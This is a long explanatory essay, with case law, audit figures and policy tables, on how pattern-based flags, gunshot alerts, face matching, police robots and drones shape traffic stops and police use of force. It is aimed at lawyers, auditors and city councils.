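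A jury can make a county pay, but only the judge can order it to end a program, although Schott's lawyers describe the result as the end of this one in the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). Because the case was against the county and its deputies, Border Patrol's algorithm can still flag drivers, and its agents can still pass the tips to other sheriffs.

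### Financial records as a trigger

Border Patrol also compares people's finances with a profile. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported in September 2026 that the agency has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyze financial activity and other data and pass names to local police. The people they name are not suspected of any specific crime. The reporters found teams near Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. CBP, which has 20 Border Patrol sectors, wouldn't say whether it has more teams.

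The case of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May, exposed the teams. A Border Patrol analyst, Matthew Phelps, reviewed Olson's criminal history and noticed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Phelps alerted a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped Olson and gave an obstructed license plate as the official reason. Police charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that Olson worked at a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking marijuana products home to Wisconsin.

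The tip was right that there were drugs in the car. But the analyst had also seen Olson's arrest record, and CBP won't say what financial activity it monitors, so outsiders can't tell whether the financial data added anything. CBP also declined to say whether it gets warrants for the data. It may not need them. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* notes that the third-party doctrine covers bank records under *United States v. Miller* (1976), and that *Chatrie* didn't change that.

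### How a traffic violation hides the flag

Parallel construction means creating an ordinary-looking explanation for an investigation to conceal how it really began. Reuters reported in 2013 that a DEA unit was passing on intelligence from sources that included the National Security Agency, and telling agents to "recreate" the trail as if they had found the suspect by normal police work. In a traffic stop, an officer gets the tip, follows the car until the driver commits a violation, and starts the report with the violation, leaving out the tip.

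Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer may make a traffic stop whenever there is probable cause of a violation, even if the officer really wants to investigate something else (Dindial and Berkowitz, *Why Police Traffic Stops Are Dangerous and Ineffective*). The practice is much older than the software. Heydari (2024) shows in *The Invisible Driver of Policing* that the federal road-safety agency spent decades training police to use traffic stops to look for other crimes. Babb said cheerfully in his deposition that under the Texas code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

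A flagged driver's legal position therefore depends heavily on whether he broke a traffic law. Schott could prove that he hadn't. In February 2025, at Border Patrol's request, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who delivered packages to families in Mexico for a small trucking company. The officer said Gutierrez Lugo was doing 50 in a 45-mile-an-hour zone. If he really was speeding, the stop was probably lawful when it began, even though the officer pulled him over because of the tip.

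Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars, which his employer said had come from customers who pay in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

A driver who did commit a violation can still challenge what the police did next. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police may not prolong a finished traffic stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. An officer who kept the driver waiting must give a reason other than the violation, and the hidden flag may be the only one. Some states go further. Washington's supreme court ruled in 1999 that the state constitution forbids stops in which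 the traffic violation is only a pretext, so in that state the legality of the stop itself can depend on the flag.

None of this helps a driver who never learns that there was a flag. Former officials told the Associated Press that Border Patrol had tried to keep the program out of court papers and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details. Babb's reports used the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge" for such tips. Facial recognition has a similar history. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) quotes a Chicago police training slide that told officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

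### What to request

A lawyer who suspects a hidden flag should ask for records from before the traffic violation, because the official account starts with the violation.

| Request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Texts and group chats with other agencies, including deleted ones | Whether a tip came before the violation |
| Log of searches and alerts for the plate in the preceding days | Who was watching the car, and with which software |
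| Dashcam and body-camera video from before the stop | Whether the violation happened, and how long the officer followed the car |
| Radio and dispatch records | Whether the officer was waiting for this car |
| The other agency's memo, and the name of its analyst | The facts behind the flag |
| The profile's criteria, with counts of flags, stops and finds | How many innocent drivers fit the profile |
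| The officer's other stops and searches | Whether minor violations regularly lead to searches |
| The drug dog's training and field records | How often its alerts are wrong |

The first two are urgent. Someone in the Border Patrol group chat that the Associated Press obtained had turned on disappearing messages, and some states delete plate records within weeks. A lawyer should send a written demand to preserve both as soon as a client describes being stopped for a minor violation and then questioned at length about his travels. Babb had deleted the group chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages.

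Sometimes the records are easy to find. In Olson's case, the Montana sergeant wrote in his report that a Border Patrol analyst had told him about the car, and a government document named the analyst's team and mentioned the financial data. A lawyer who had asked only about the license plate might have missed why both documents mattered.

Public records requests are a weaker tool. CBP told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records from the reporters. A court can order an agency to hand them over, but a prosecutor may drop the case first, which helps the defendant but keeps the program hidden. In a criminal case, the defense should explain how the records bear on whether the stop or its length was lawful. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defendant, but courts disagree about whether this includes evidence useful only for a suppression motion.

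A police auditor doesn't need to wait for a lawsuit. The auditor can take traffic stops that ended in a search and only a warning, and look for the same plates in the search log and officers' messages from earlier that day. The auditor can then compare how often police found something in searches that followed a tip and in other searches. The Institute for Justice reports that Texas police searched drivers or vehicles in 379,680 of about 7.2 million stops in 2022 and found contraband in substantially less than half of those searches. If searches that follow tips succeed less often than that, officers would do better without the tips.

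### Whether a flag can justify a stop

If there was no violation, police need reasonable suspicion to stop a driver. The government's best precedent for basing that suspicion on the driver's route is *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). A Border Patrol agent in Arizona stopped a minivan after a sensor detected it on a back road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. The van was passing during a shift change, its registered address was in an area known for smuggling, and the driver and children behaved oddly. Although each fact had an innocent explanation, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop and told judges to consider all the facts together, allowing for the agent's experience.

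The government can argue that pattern analysis does the same with better records. One former official described the program to the Associated Press as a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop in the field. The government can also cite *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that facts don't lose their value as evidence just because they appear in a drug-courier profile.

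But the facts have to justify suspicion without the profile. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), an agent stopped a man at an airport partly because he came from a city known as a source of cocaine, arrived early in the morning and had no checked luggage. The justices held that this wasn't enough for reasonable suspicion, because such facts describe "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". The agent in *Arvizu* had also seen several of the suspicious details himself and could explain each one to a judge.

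Babb couldn't explain the reasons for the stop, but that alone wouldn't have made it unlawful. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may act on another agency's bulletin without knowing the reasons for it, if the agency that issued it had reasonable suspicion. Someone therefore has to present the facts behind that suspicion in court, and an agency that insists on keeping its criteria secret will have trouble doing so.

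A judge or reviewer can test a flag by ignoring that software produced it and looking at the remaining facts. For Schott, those are one overnight trip and a meeting with a colleague, which isn't close to enough. For Olson, they are an old criminal history and "financial activity patterns" that nobody can weigh because they are unspecified. Zayas's case is harder, because nine short trips on known trafficking routes might count for something, especially with other evidence, but a judge would want to know how many law-abiding people make similar trips.

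No appeals court appears to have decided whether a pattern flag alone can justify a stop. Police usually rely on the traffic violation, so the issue rarely comes up. The Schott verdict is a hint that a flag isn't enough, since the lack of a lane violation would hardly have mattered if the flag alone had justified the stop, but a jury verdict isn't precedent. The ruling in *Kyle* could matter more if other courts adopt it, because police would then need a warrant for some of the travel records used to make flags.

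Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told 404 Media that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated". That is right about a label or score alone, but goes too far if it means that facts found by software can never count. A judge can weigh a list of real trips regardless of who or what compiled it.

### Gunshot alerts, address scores and face matches

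Gunshot detectors are a useful comparison because they at least respond to an event. Microphones pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from, and a reviewer at the company listens before police get an alert. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's inspector general, covers 50,176 alerts that police received between January 2020 and May 2021 and that the company classified as probable gunshots. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent.

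The other 91 percent of alerts weren't necessarily false, since a shooter can leave no evidence behind. The company has claimed 97 percent accuracy, but that figure depends on police customers reporting errors, and an officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the alert was wrong.

The inspector general tied 1,056 stops directly to alerts, about 2 percent of the total, and found another 1,366 possibly related stops by searching officers' written reports. Some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop someone or pat them down, which treated the area's history as evidence against a person for being there. The city had sensors in only 12 of its 22 police districts, so someone doing the same thing in the other 10 could not have attracted that suspicion.

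In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a stop with a stronger basis than the Chicago stops, because the officer arrived within minutes of a specific shooting rather than relying on old alerts. He was responding to a gunshot alert and a report of cars leaving the scene in Peoria, Illinois, in the middle of the night, when he stopped the only car he saw coming from that block. The court upheld the stop because of all the circumstances, but questioned whether a single alert would have been enough.

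The immigration agency ICE uses a tool called ELITE, built by Palantir, to decide where to look for people. It combines government and commercial data into files on possible deportation targets, maps the targets and gives each address a confidence score. In a 2025 court case in Oregon, an ICE officer testified that the tool, which he compared to Google Maps, shows how many people live in an area and how likely they are to be there. The raid at issue had come from an ELITE lead, and he didn't know what data had produced that lead.

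Laperruque concludes that the software's rating drove the raid. One officer's testimony supports this for the choice of place, but it gives less information about how agents chose whom to detain once they arrived. It also shows that the officer couldn't have spotted a bad lead by examining the reasons for it. A confidence score for an address is not evidence about a next-door neighbor who walks outside, so agents would need separate facts for anyone they stopped there.

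An agent may have better evidence of a person's status than a face match. ICE agents scan people's faces with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, and Associated Press reporters rarely saw them ask for consent. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee they treat an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

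This is Congressman Thompson's summary of what officials told him, not a published policy. In NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security stressed that the app doesn't scrape social media or rely on publicly available data. That statement covers the app's sources but not what an agent may do with a match. If Thompson's account is accurate, ICE has allowed its officers to disregard the document that could show them the app is wrong. A lawyer for someone detained this way should ask for the time of the scan, the match result, any instructions to officers about conflicting documents, and a record of every document the person offered.

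## Deciding what an unarmed robot or drone may do

Images from a robot or drone are easier to check than a secret profile. Most of the risk comes from the choice of where to send the machine, which may depend on a captain, a programmed route or an alert from other software. A city council or police commission can settle much of this before approving the purchase, when it has more leverage than it will later.

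### Five questions before approval

| Question | A rule an auditor can check | A rule nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks may it do? | Barricaded suspects, missing people and chemical leaks, with a new vote for anything else | Public safety situations |
| Who controls it? | The unit, the rank of the officer who approves each use, and a list of functions that run without a person | Trained personnel |
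| What does it record? | Every sensor, how long police keep each kind of data, and who else gets it | Footage kept as needed |
| What may launch it, and what may follow? | The types of calls and alerts, and the separate facts officers need before a stop | Situational awareness |
| How does the department report each use? | Date, place, reason, approving officer and result, published every quarter | A yearly total |

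Who controls an unarmed robot or drone depends on the kind of machine. A person steers a remotely operated robot, so someone has to decide on each use. A robot that patrols by itself follows a programmed route, and the only human decision may be to approve that route. After that, the robot can film passersby without anyone needing a reason to film a particular person.

Many machines combine human and automatic control. A pilot may choose the address while software handles the takeoff, the flight and the landing, or keeps the camera on a moving person. A council should therefore ask the department to list the automatic functions one by one, including those it doesn't plan to use. If the software can also launch the drone without a person's command, there may be no person making the decision.

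### New York's disclosure law

New York City documents its police machines unusually well because of a 2020 law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act. The New York Police Department (NYPD) must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology, and the public has 45 days to comment. Each policy must cover ten subjects, including the technology's capabilities, the rules for its use, data retention, outside access and safety.

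If the police improve an existing technology or find a new use for it, they only have to publish an addendum, with no public comment. So whether the public can comment on a robot depends on whether it counts as a new technology or as another camera. The law also requires only disclosure, so the council can't use it to refuse a machine.

The police inspector general, whose office is part of New York City's Department of Investigation (DOI), must audit the policies every year. The first review, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing* (2022), concluded that a full audit was impossible because the 36 policies were too general. In 33 of them, the NYPD wrote that there were no known health and safety issues, but it admitted that it had done no new research to find out. The inspector general made 15 recommendations, and the NYPD rejected 14.

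### The robot dog

The NYPD leased a Spot robot dog from Boston Dynamics, which it called Digidog, and used it three times in 2021. Critics saw the robot as a symbol of aggressive policing in poor neighborhoods and objected to the cost. The department gave it up that April, after the mayor's office decided it was "creepy, alienating" and sent the wrong message. Under the next mayor, Eric Adams, the department bought two newer models and announced them in April 2023.

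The NYPD published neither a new policy nor an addendum for these robots, because its 2021 policy on "situational awareness cameras" already mentioned Digidog. In *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (New York City Department of Investigation, May 2024), the inspector general objected that the new robots were much more than cameras. Each had a thermal camera and an arm that could open doors and lift about 24 pounds. The police had also bought a gas detector and a laser scanner that makes a three-dimensional model of a room. The arm alone deserved a public explanation, because a robot that can open a door can film places that no officer could see from the hallway.

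The public rules also differed from the ones the operators had. Under the public policy, only the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, could authorize the robot. The operators' guide, a page and a half long, left that out, so an operator who relied on it could have skipped the required approval. The guide also banned weapons on the robot, but the public policy did not include that ban.

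The public policy also did not mention the manufacturer's warnings. Boston Dynamics tells operators to keep people at least two meters away, warns of broken bones and amputated fingers, and advises against using the robot in homes. The NYPD used it in a residential building in July 2023. That may have been sensible, since a clumsy robot can be much less dangerous than an armed confrontation. But the department had no written safeguards specific to Digidog. The approving officer should have to write down why the risk was worth taking.

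The robots went out only five times across both periods, far from the constant surveillance some critics feared. One of the two uses in 2023 was by the fire department, after a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan. A robot is clearly useful there because the rest of the building might fall on anyone who goes in.

In May 2023 the Los Angeles city council voted 8 to 4 to accept a donated robot dog worth about $280,000, on the condition that the police report every quarter on how they used it. Council members get these reports automatically, whereas New York's inspector general has to request such records and may not receive them. A quarterly report should also include every request for the robot that a commander made and was refused, since refusals are the best evidence that the approval step works.

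The strongest example of a robot dog protecting people is from March 2024, when Massachusetts state police sent one into a Cape Cod house where a man with a rifle had barricaded himself. It found him in the basement, and he shot it three times. Police later arrested him. If an officer or a police dog had gone in first, the man might have shot them instead.

### Robots that patrol by themselves

The Knightscope K5 is a security robot that weighs 398 pounds, stands over five feet tall and drives itself at up to three miles an hour. The NYPD put one in the Times Square subway station on September 22, 2023, to patrol a fixed passageway from midnight to 6 a.m. The department's camera policy called for a request and a supervisor's approval for each use, but the Chief of Transit approved K5's route once, and that approval covered every night.

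Mayor Adams promised that K5, which had 16 microphones, would record video but not audio. But according to the police policy, the department kept both video and "acoustic data" from the robot for 30 days, and the inspector general judged the policy's statement accurate. A council can avoid this kind of confusion by having the vendor demonstrate every sensor and listing them all in the approval.

The mayor also said that an officer would accompany the robot at all times. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trial couldn't save any officer's time. The police retired K5 in February 2024. When the inspector general asked for the results, the NYPD provided only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the trial began. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the robot deterred any crime or how many passengers used its button to reach a live person.

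A city should test the emergency button on a police robot before relying on it. In Huntington Park, California, in 2019, a woman saw a fight break out in a park and pressed the button on a police K5. A recorded voice told her to step out of the way, and the robot kept moving, later playing a reminder to keep the park clean. Calls from the button went to Knightscope, the robot's manufacturer, not the police. Another bystander phoned 911, and an ambulance crew took away a woman with a head injury. The robot was probably worse than no robot, because it delayed a witness who was trying to get help. A commission could have found the fault by pressing the button once during a demonstration.

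A self-driving robot can also hurt people directly. In 2016 a K5 ran over a 16-month-old child at a shopping center, and the next year another drove into a fountain in Washington, D.C., after failing to detect some steps. The inspector general couldn't confirm that New York used the same model, and newer versions may be better. Still, the NYPD had no basis for saying that the K5 had no known safety issues.

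The NYPD accepted five of the seven recommendations in the May 2024 report, including one for a separate Digidog policy. But it had not published that policy by the end of the year, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025). The NYPD rejected the other two recommendations because the POST Act didn't explicitly require them. One was to track whether officers used each technology as described and without a disparate impact on protected groups. The other was to disclose the potential disparate impacts of the technologies themselves.

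### Drones sent to emergency calls

New York's drones have spread much faster than its robots. The NYPD announced its drone program in December 2018 with 14 drones and had about 100 by late 2024. The figures below come from the New York City Department of Investigation's December 2024 report on drones, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police*.

| Year | All deployments | Emergency-call program | Emergency or "other situation" approved by the Chief of Department | Everything else, including training |
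|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 119 | – | 0 | 119 |
| 2020 | 78 | – | 0 | 78 |
| 2021 | 75 | – | 0 | 75 |
| 2022 | 136 | – | 5 | 131 |
| 2023 | 540 | – | 387 | 153 |
| 2024 (nine months) | 2,871 | 1,715 | 817 | 339 |

Hostage or barricade situations and search and rescue, the uses easiest to defend, accounted for 86 deployments in 2024, or 3 percent, although some emergency-call flights also looked for missing people. Outside the emergency-call program, 71 percent of deployments fell into the broad category that required only the chief's approval. A council that wants to limit drones to certain tasks shouldn't allow such a category, or should at least make the police describe each use of it.

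New York police have kept adding tasks for their drones. Over Labor Day weekend in 2023, they planned to send drones in response to complaints about large gatherings, including private parties. They have used drones to spot teenagers riding on top of subway trains, and they bought equipment for dropping floats to struggling swimmers. By August 2026 they were using drones to look for sharks, according to Police1's *NYPD drones monitoring beaches for sharks* (2026). Few people would object to a drone that looks for sharks or drops floats, but more might object to one sent to a backyard party, and it is hard to see why one approval should cover all of these uses.

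The emergency-call program, which the city announced in November 2024, keeps ten drones on the roofs of police buildings in five commands. Pilots at Fort Totten, a base in Queens, fly them to searches for missing people, reports of robbery and grand larceny, and gunshot alerts.

The public policy required a senior officer to request each drone flight and a technical unit to decide whether the request was appropriate. In practice, the pilots in the emergency-call program monitored 911 calls and could launch without a request, and several other units flew drones without involving the technical unit. So most flights in 2024 went through neither check.

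Requiring a captain to approve every drone flight would defeat the purpose of arriving quickly. A better rule would list the calls that justify a launch, let the pilot decide which of them to fly to, and require the pilot to log the reason for each flight. An auditor could then compare the log with the 911 record, much as auditors can check logs of license plate searches.

The inspector general also found automatic functions that the police had not disclosed. Some NYPD drones could take off, fly and land without a pilot, and some could lock a camera onto a person or car and follow it. One model could launch itself when a security alarm went off. The records didn't show that police were using these functions, although the department said drones in the emergency-call program would fly themselves to the location of a call. The policy also didn't mention that other drones could break windows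 to enter a building.

The NYPD's ban on facial recognition software applied only to the drone itself, so police could take a still image from the video and run it through facial recognition afterward. To prevent that, a council has to restrict how police use the footage as well as what they attach to the drone.

Constitutional law leaves much of this to local rules. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court let officers look into a fenced backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet without a warrant. But the Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that scanning a home with a thermal camera is a search, at least if the public doesn't commonly use such devices. Thermal cameras have become much cheaper since then, so police may argue that the public now commonly uses them. A council can avoid that argument by requiring a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home, except in an emergency.

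The inspector general asked for all deployment records in May 2024. Partial records arrived on December 13, five days before the report came out, and covered only the Transit Bureau's flights, so the office couldn't determine whether the police had followed their own policy. The NYPD accepted all ten recommendations, the first of which was a correction about who operates the drones (NYPD, 2025). It revised the policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in February 2026, citing an amendment to the POST Act (NYPD, 2026). Meanwhile, the inspector general's job needed filling, and the DOI said in May that it had felt it needed to wait for its own new commissioner before appointing someone (Sussman, 2026).

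### Chula Vista's records

Chula Vista, California, started the country's first drone-as-first-responder program in 2018, and it publishes more than most cities. Its police post flight data online, including where drones went and for what kind of call, so outsiders can check the city's account. When reporters analyzed almost 10,000 flights in 2024, about one in ten had no stated purpose and matched no relevant 911 call, though some of those may be clerical gaps. Outsiders could not have made that comparison in New York.

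The city has been much less willing to release the video. Arturo Castañares, a local newspaper publisher, asked in 2021 for a month of drone footage. The city refused, arguing that all of it was exempt as investigative records, and a trial judge agreed. A state appeals court reversed that decision in *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023).

The court held that police can withhold footage that belongs to an investigative file or that they recorded to find out whether someone had broken the law. But the exemption doesn't cover a flight that was only a factual inquiry, such as a look at a stranded motorist or a mountain lion. The court sent the case back so that the city could sort the videos.

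The videos that are easiest to release may show people who did nothing wrong. A stranded driver, for example, might not want a newspaper to have the recording. Deleting the footage quickly protects the driver but destroys evidence of what police were filming. Keeping the flight log for years and most of the video for a few weeks seems a reasonable compromise, as long as police preserve any video that someone has requested. New York's limit is 30 days, with extensions for lawsuits and records requests.

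Other cities have begun to add reporting rules. In August 2026, the New Orleans council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). These reports would be most useful if they listed each flight separately, because readers can't tell from a total whether police sent a drone to a shooting or a loud party.

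### Launching on an alert

Police launch some drones because someone phoned for help and others because of a software alert, as New York's police do with gunshot alerts. Flock, the plate-reader company, bought the drone company Aerodome in 2024 and markets drones that police can send after a car when a camera detects a wanted plate.

A drone could provide a better check on plate alerts, because its pilot can read the plate and see what kind of vehicle it is before any officer approaches with a drawn gun. But if the department treats the launch as confirmation of the alert, the drone will follow the wrong family when the alert is mistaken. Before the drone follows the car any farther, the pilot should make the same checks as an officer driving behind it.

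A gunshot alert is harder to check because there is no number to compare. Judging by Chicago's record, a department that sends a drone to every alert should expect most flights to find nothing. Such flights can be useful, since a pilot who sees an empty street can tell officers to slow down. They become dangerous when the only person in view is a man walking his dog. He is on the screen because he was near the alert, so his presence there shouldn't count again as evidence against him. The rule should require pilots to report what they see, such as a weapon or an injured person, and forbid them to call anyone a suspect because of the alert.

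No drone should launch on either kind of alert without a person's approval. Otherwise the alert is in effect a decision to film someone, and any mistakes in the hot list or by the microphones lead to flights.

### Evidence for the benefits

The main promise of drones is faster response. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that a drone pilot program in Oceanside, California, cut response times for top-priority calls by half. In New York, the police's average end-to-end response time for crimes in progress was 15 minutes and 21 seconds, according to Police1's *Report finds NYPD, FDNY response times getting longer* (2026). amNY reported Mayor Adams's statement that drones sometimes arrived "in as little as a minute", but that is a best case and can't fairly be compared with the average for officers.

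An average response time can also mislead if it counts the drone's arrival as the response. Suppose officers take eight minutes to reach each of 100 urgent calls, and a drone reaches 60 of them in two minutes. The average time until something arrives drops from 8 minutes to 4.4, a cut of 45 percent, although no officer gets there any sooner. Early video is still useful, especially if it shows which door a gunman went through. But video can't stop a beating or treat a cardiac arrest, although a drone carrying a defibrillator could help with the latter. Departments should publish drone and officer arrival times separately.

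Drones may also let police send fewer officers. According to Chula Vista's running totals, drones have avoided the need for a patrol car on roughly a fifth to a quarter of flights. That could free a lot of time, and it spares people an encounter that might have gone badly. Oakland's leaders have argued that drones help make up for a shortage of officers, according to the Oakland Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Published Reports*. But the saving is smaller if some of these calls would never have got a patrol car anyway, or if others lead to a second 911 call later because nobody dealt with the problem. A department can check for repeat calls from the same address.

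Flight counts show even less. Police in Orlando, Florida, deployed drones more than 900 times between October and June while testing their program, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether the flights were useful. Nassau County, next to New York City, designed its $1 million program for active shooters, barricaded suspects and pursuits (Asbury, 2026, in *Drones and policing*). But ABC7 New York's *Nassau County announces $1M drone first responder program* (2026) reports that an official at the announcement also spoke of drones "patrolling". A drone that patrols isn't answering a call, so the county should settle whether it has approved drones for patrols or for answering calls.

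Unarmed drones can also cause accidents. On June 30, 2026, an NYPD drone malfunctioned and fell near the World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn, and its battery caught fire on the pavement, according to sUAS News' *Drone as first responder?* (2026). The inspector general had criticized the department 18 months earlier for not disclosing the risks of falling drones and burning batteries.

The on-and-off trial suggested for plate alerts would also work for drones, as long as they could still fly when someone's life was at risk. A city could compare how soon officers arrived, how many went, how often they used force, and how many uninvolved people the drones filmed.

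## Deciding who may use force through a machine

Police can arm an unarmed robot by attaching a weapon to it. Dallas police did this in July 2016, when they killed a gunman with an explosive on a bomb squad's robot. According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022), they were the first police to kill a suspect with a robot.

### The Dallas standoff

On the evening of July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a protest march in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine more. Other officers cornered him on the second floor of a college building, although early reports put him in a parking garage. A negotiator talked to him for about two hours. Johnson said he wanted to kill white officers and claimed to have planted bombs downtown, but police later found none. He also exchanged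 fire with officers.

Police Chief David Brown asked his SWAT team for a way to end the standoff without exposing more officers. By his own account, they took 15 or 20 minutes to come up with the idea of using a robot to deliver a bomb. He asked how much explosive they meant to use, and his only guidance was not to bring the building down. Officers put about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the arm of the bomb squad's robot. An operator steered the robot close to Johnson, and early on July 8 police set off the charge and killed him.

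Brown said afterward that police "saw no other option", and that the alternatives "would have exposed our officers to grave danger". *Weapons* (2024), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a bill on armed robots, quotes him at more length. In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict the officers involved. A grand jury decides only whether there is enough evidence for criminal charges, and it gives no reasons, so its decision set no rule for later police chiefs.

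People clearly made the decisions in Dallas. Police picked out Johnson because he was shooting at them, the chief approved the plan, an operator drove the robot, and a person set off the charge. No software suggested any of it. But the robot's purpose changed. Dallas had it to keep officers away from explosives, and in about 20 minutes police turned it into a way to deliver an explosive charge. A city council that had approved the robot for bomb disposal would have had no reason to discuss using it to kill someone.

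### Later uses of force

Police have since used force through robots in other standoffs, mostly without killing anyone. In 2018, state police in Maine had a robot place an explosive at a house in Dixmont where an armed man had barricaded himself. The blast wrecked the house, but he survived. In September 2024, a SWAT team in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to fire tear gas at an armed man in a motel room, then drove the robot onto him after he came out.

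It is unclear how often police use force through robots. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that police "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" against armed people who have barricaded themselves, according to Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. He presented this as an established tactic. Most robot force is therefore probably tear gas used in standoffs, which a debate only about killing would miss.

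The Lubbock robot also hurt the man without using a weapon. A rule that applies only to "armed" robots would have covered the tear gas but not the operator driving a heavy machine onto him.

### What the force standard requires

The Constitution has no separate standard for robots, so the reasonableness test from *Graham v. Connor* also applies to force used through them. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) adds a rule for deadly force. After a Memphis officer shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence after a burglary, the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They should also warn him first if feasible.

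A court would probably have found the Dallas killing lawful under both cases. Johnson had just murdered five people, still had a rifle and refused to surrender. *Garner* is about suspects who run away, but it would be odd to give more protection to a suspect who stays and shoots.

Under *Graham*, judges must also allow for the split-second decisions that officers make on the scene. An operator behind cover usually has more time and can take a second look, so a judge should be less forgiving of a hasty mistake. But the operator may see less, because the camera shows a narrow picture, perhaps through smoke, and a bystander can be just outside it. An officer who uses force based on that picture should have to explain why he thought it was good enough.

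In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider what led up to an officer's use of force, not only the moment of danger when the officer fired. Loading a charge and driving a robot into position takes minutes, during which a suspect may put down his gun or somebody else may walk into the room. The approval may be out of date by then, so a commander has to judge the threat again just before force is used.

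### Whether a robot removes the justification

The main argument against killing through a machine accepts the existing law and has five steps.

1. Police may use deadly force only against someone who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury.
2. When police kill, the person under threat is often the officer who fires.
3. An officer who operates a robot from a safe place is not under that threat.
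4. Danger to the operator therefore can't justify deadly force through the robot.
5. So police may kill through a machine only when the suspect immediately threatens somebody else.

The first step simplifies the law slightly. *Garner* uses the word "significant" to describe the threat, though most police policies use "immediate" or "imminent". The second step is clearly true of traffic stops and foot chases. Most of the disagreement is about the last step, because "somebody else" can include other officers.

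Brown's explanation for Dallas depended on this. He said that the other ways of ending the standoff would have endangered officers, presumably by sending them in after Johnson. He didn't claim that the robot's operator was in danger. But the officers would have faced that danger only if Brown had chosen to send them in. If police may count it as an immediate threat, almost any armed man who refuses to come out poses one, even if he has shot at nobody. A better argument for Dallas is that some officers had to stay close enough to keep Johnson from escaping, and he was shooting at them. For somebody who accepts the five steps, the case then depends on whether those officers could have contained him from behind better cover, which is a question of fact.

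The usual reply, that a robot protects its operator and does nothing for bystanders, is correct and is included in the last step of the argument. The difference a robot makes depends on who would be in danger if officers held back.

| Situation | Who is in danger if officers hold back | Does the argument allow deadly force by robot? |
|---|---|---|
| An armed man alone in a sealed building | Nobody nearby | No, police can wait |
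| A man threatening only to kill himself | The man | No |
| A gunman firing into a street | Anyone in range | Yes, unless police can clear the street |
| A gunman killing hostages | The hostages | Yes, but an explosive may kill them too |
| Johnson in Dallas | Officers holding the hallway, and people downtown if he got out or had planted bombs | Disputed |

A robot seems most justified when a gunman is holding hostages, but that is also when a pound of explosive is least suitable. A police marksman can sometimes hit a gunman without hitting a hostage, but nobody can aim a blast that well. The best case for an explosive robot is therefore fairly narrow. The gunman has to be threatening people who can't get away but are far enough from him to survive the explosion.

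Supporters of the robot also have a legal argument. Federal courts generally ask whether the force was reasonable, and they don't require police to choose the least harmful option. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld an officer's ramming of a fleeing car, which left the driver paralyzed, partly because the driver had created the danger to others. So the five steps are stronger as a basis for local policy than as a constitutional claim. They may be more useful in court in California, where a 2019 law allows deadly force only when it is necessary to defend human life. Police there would find it harder to show necessity if a robot could have watched the door until morning.

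A robot can also make killing less likely, because an officer who isn't afraid for his life can wait. The Massachusetts man who shot a robot dog three times was later arrested alive. But the benefit comes from keeping officers at a distance, which an unarmed robot does equally well.

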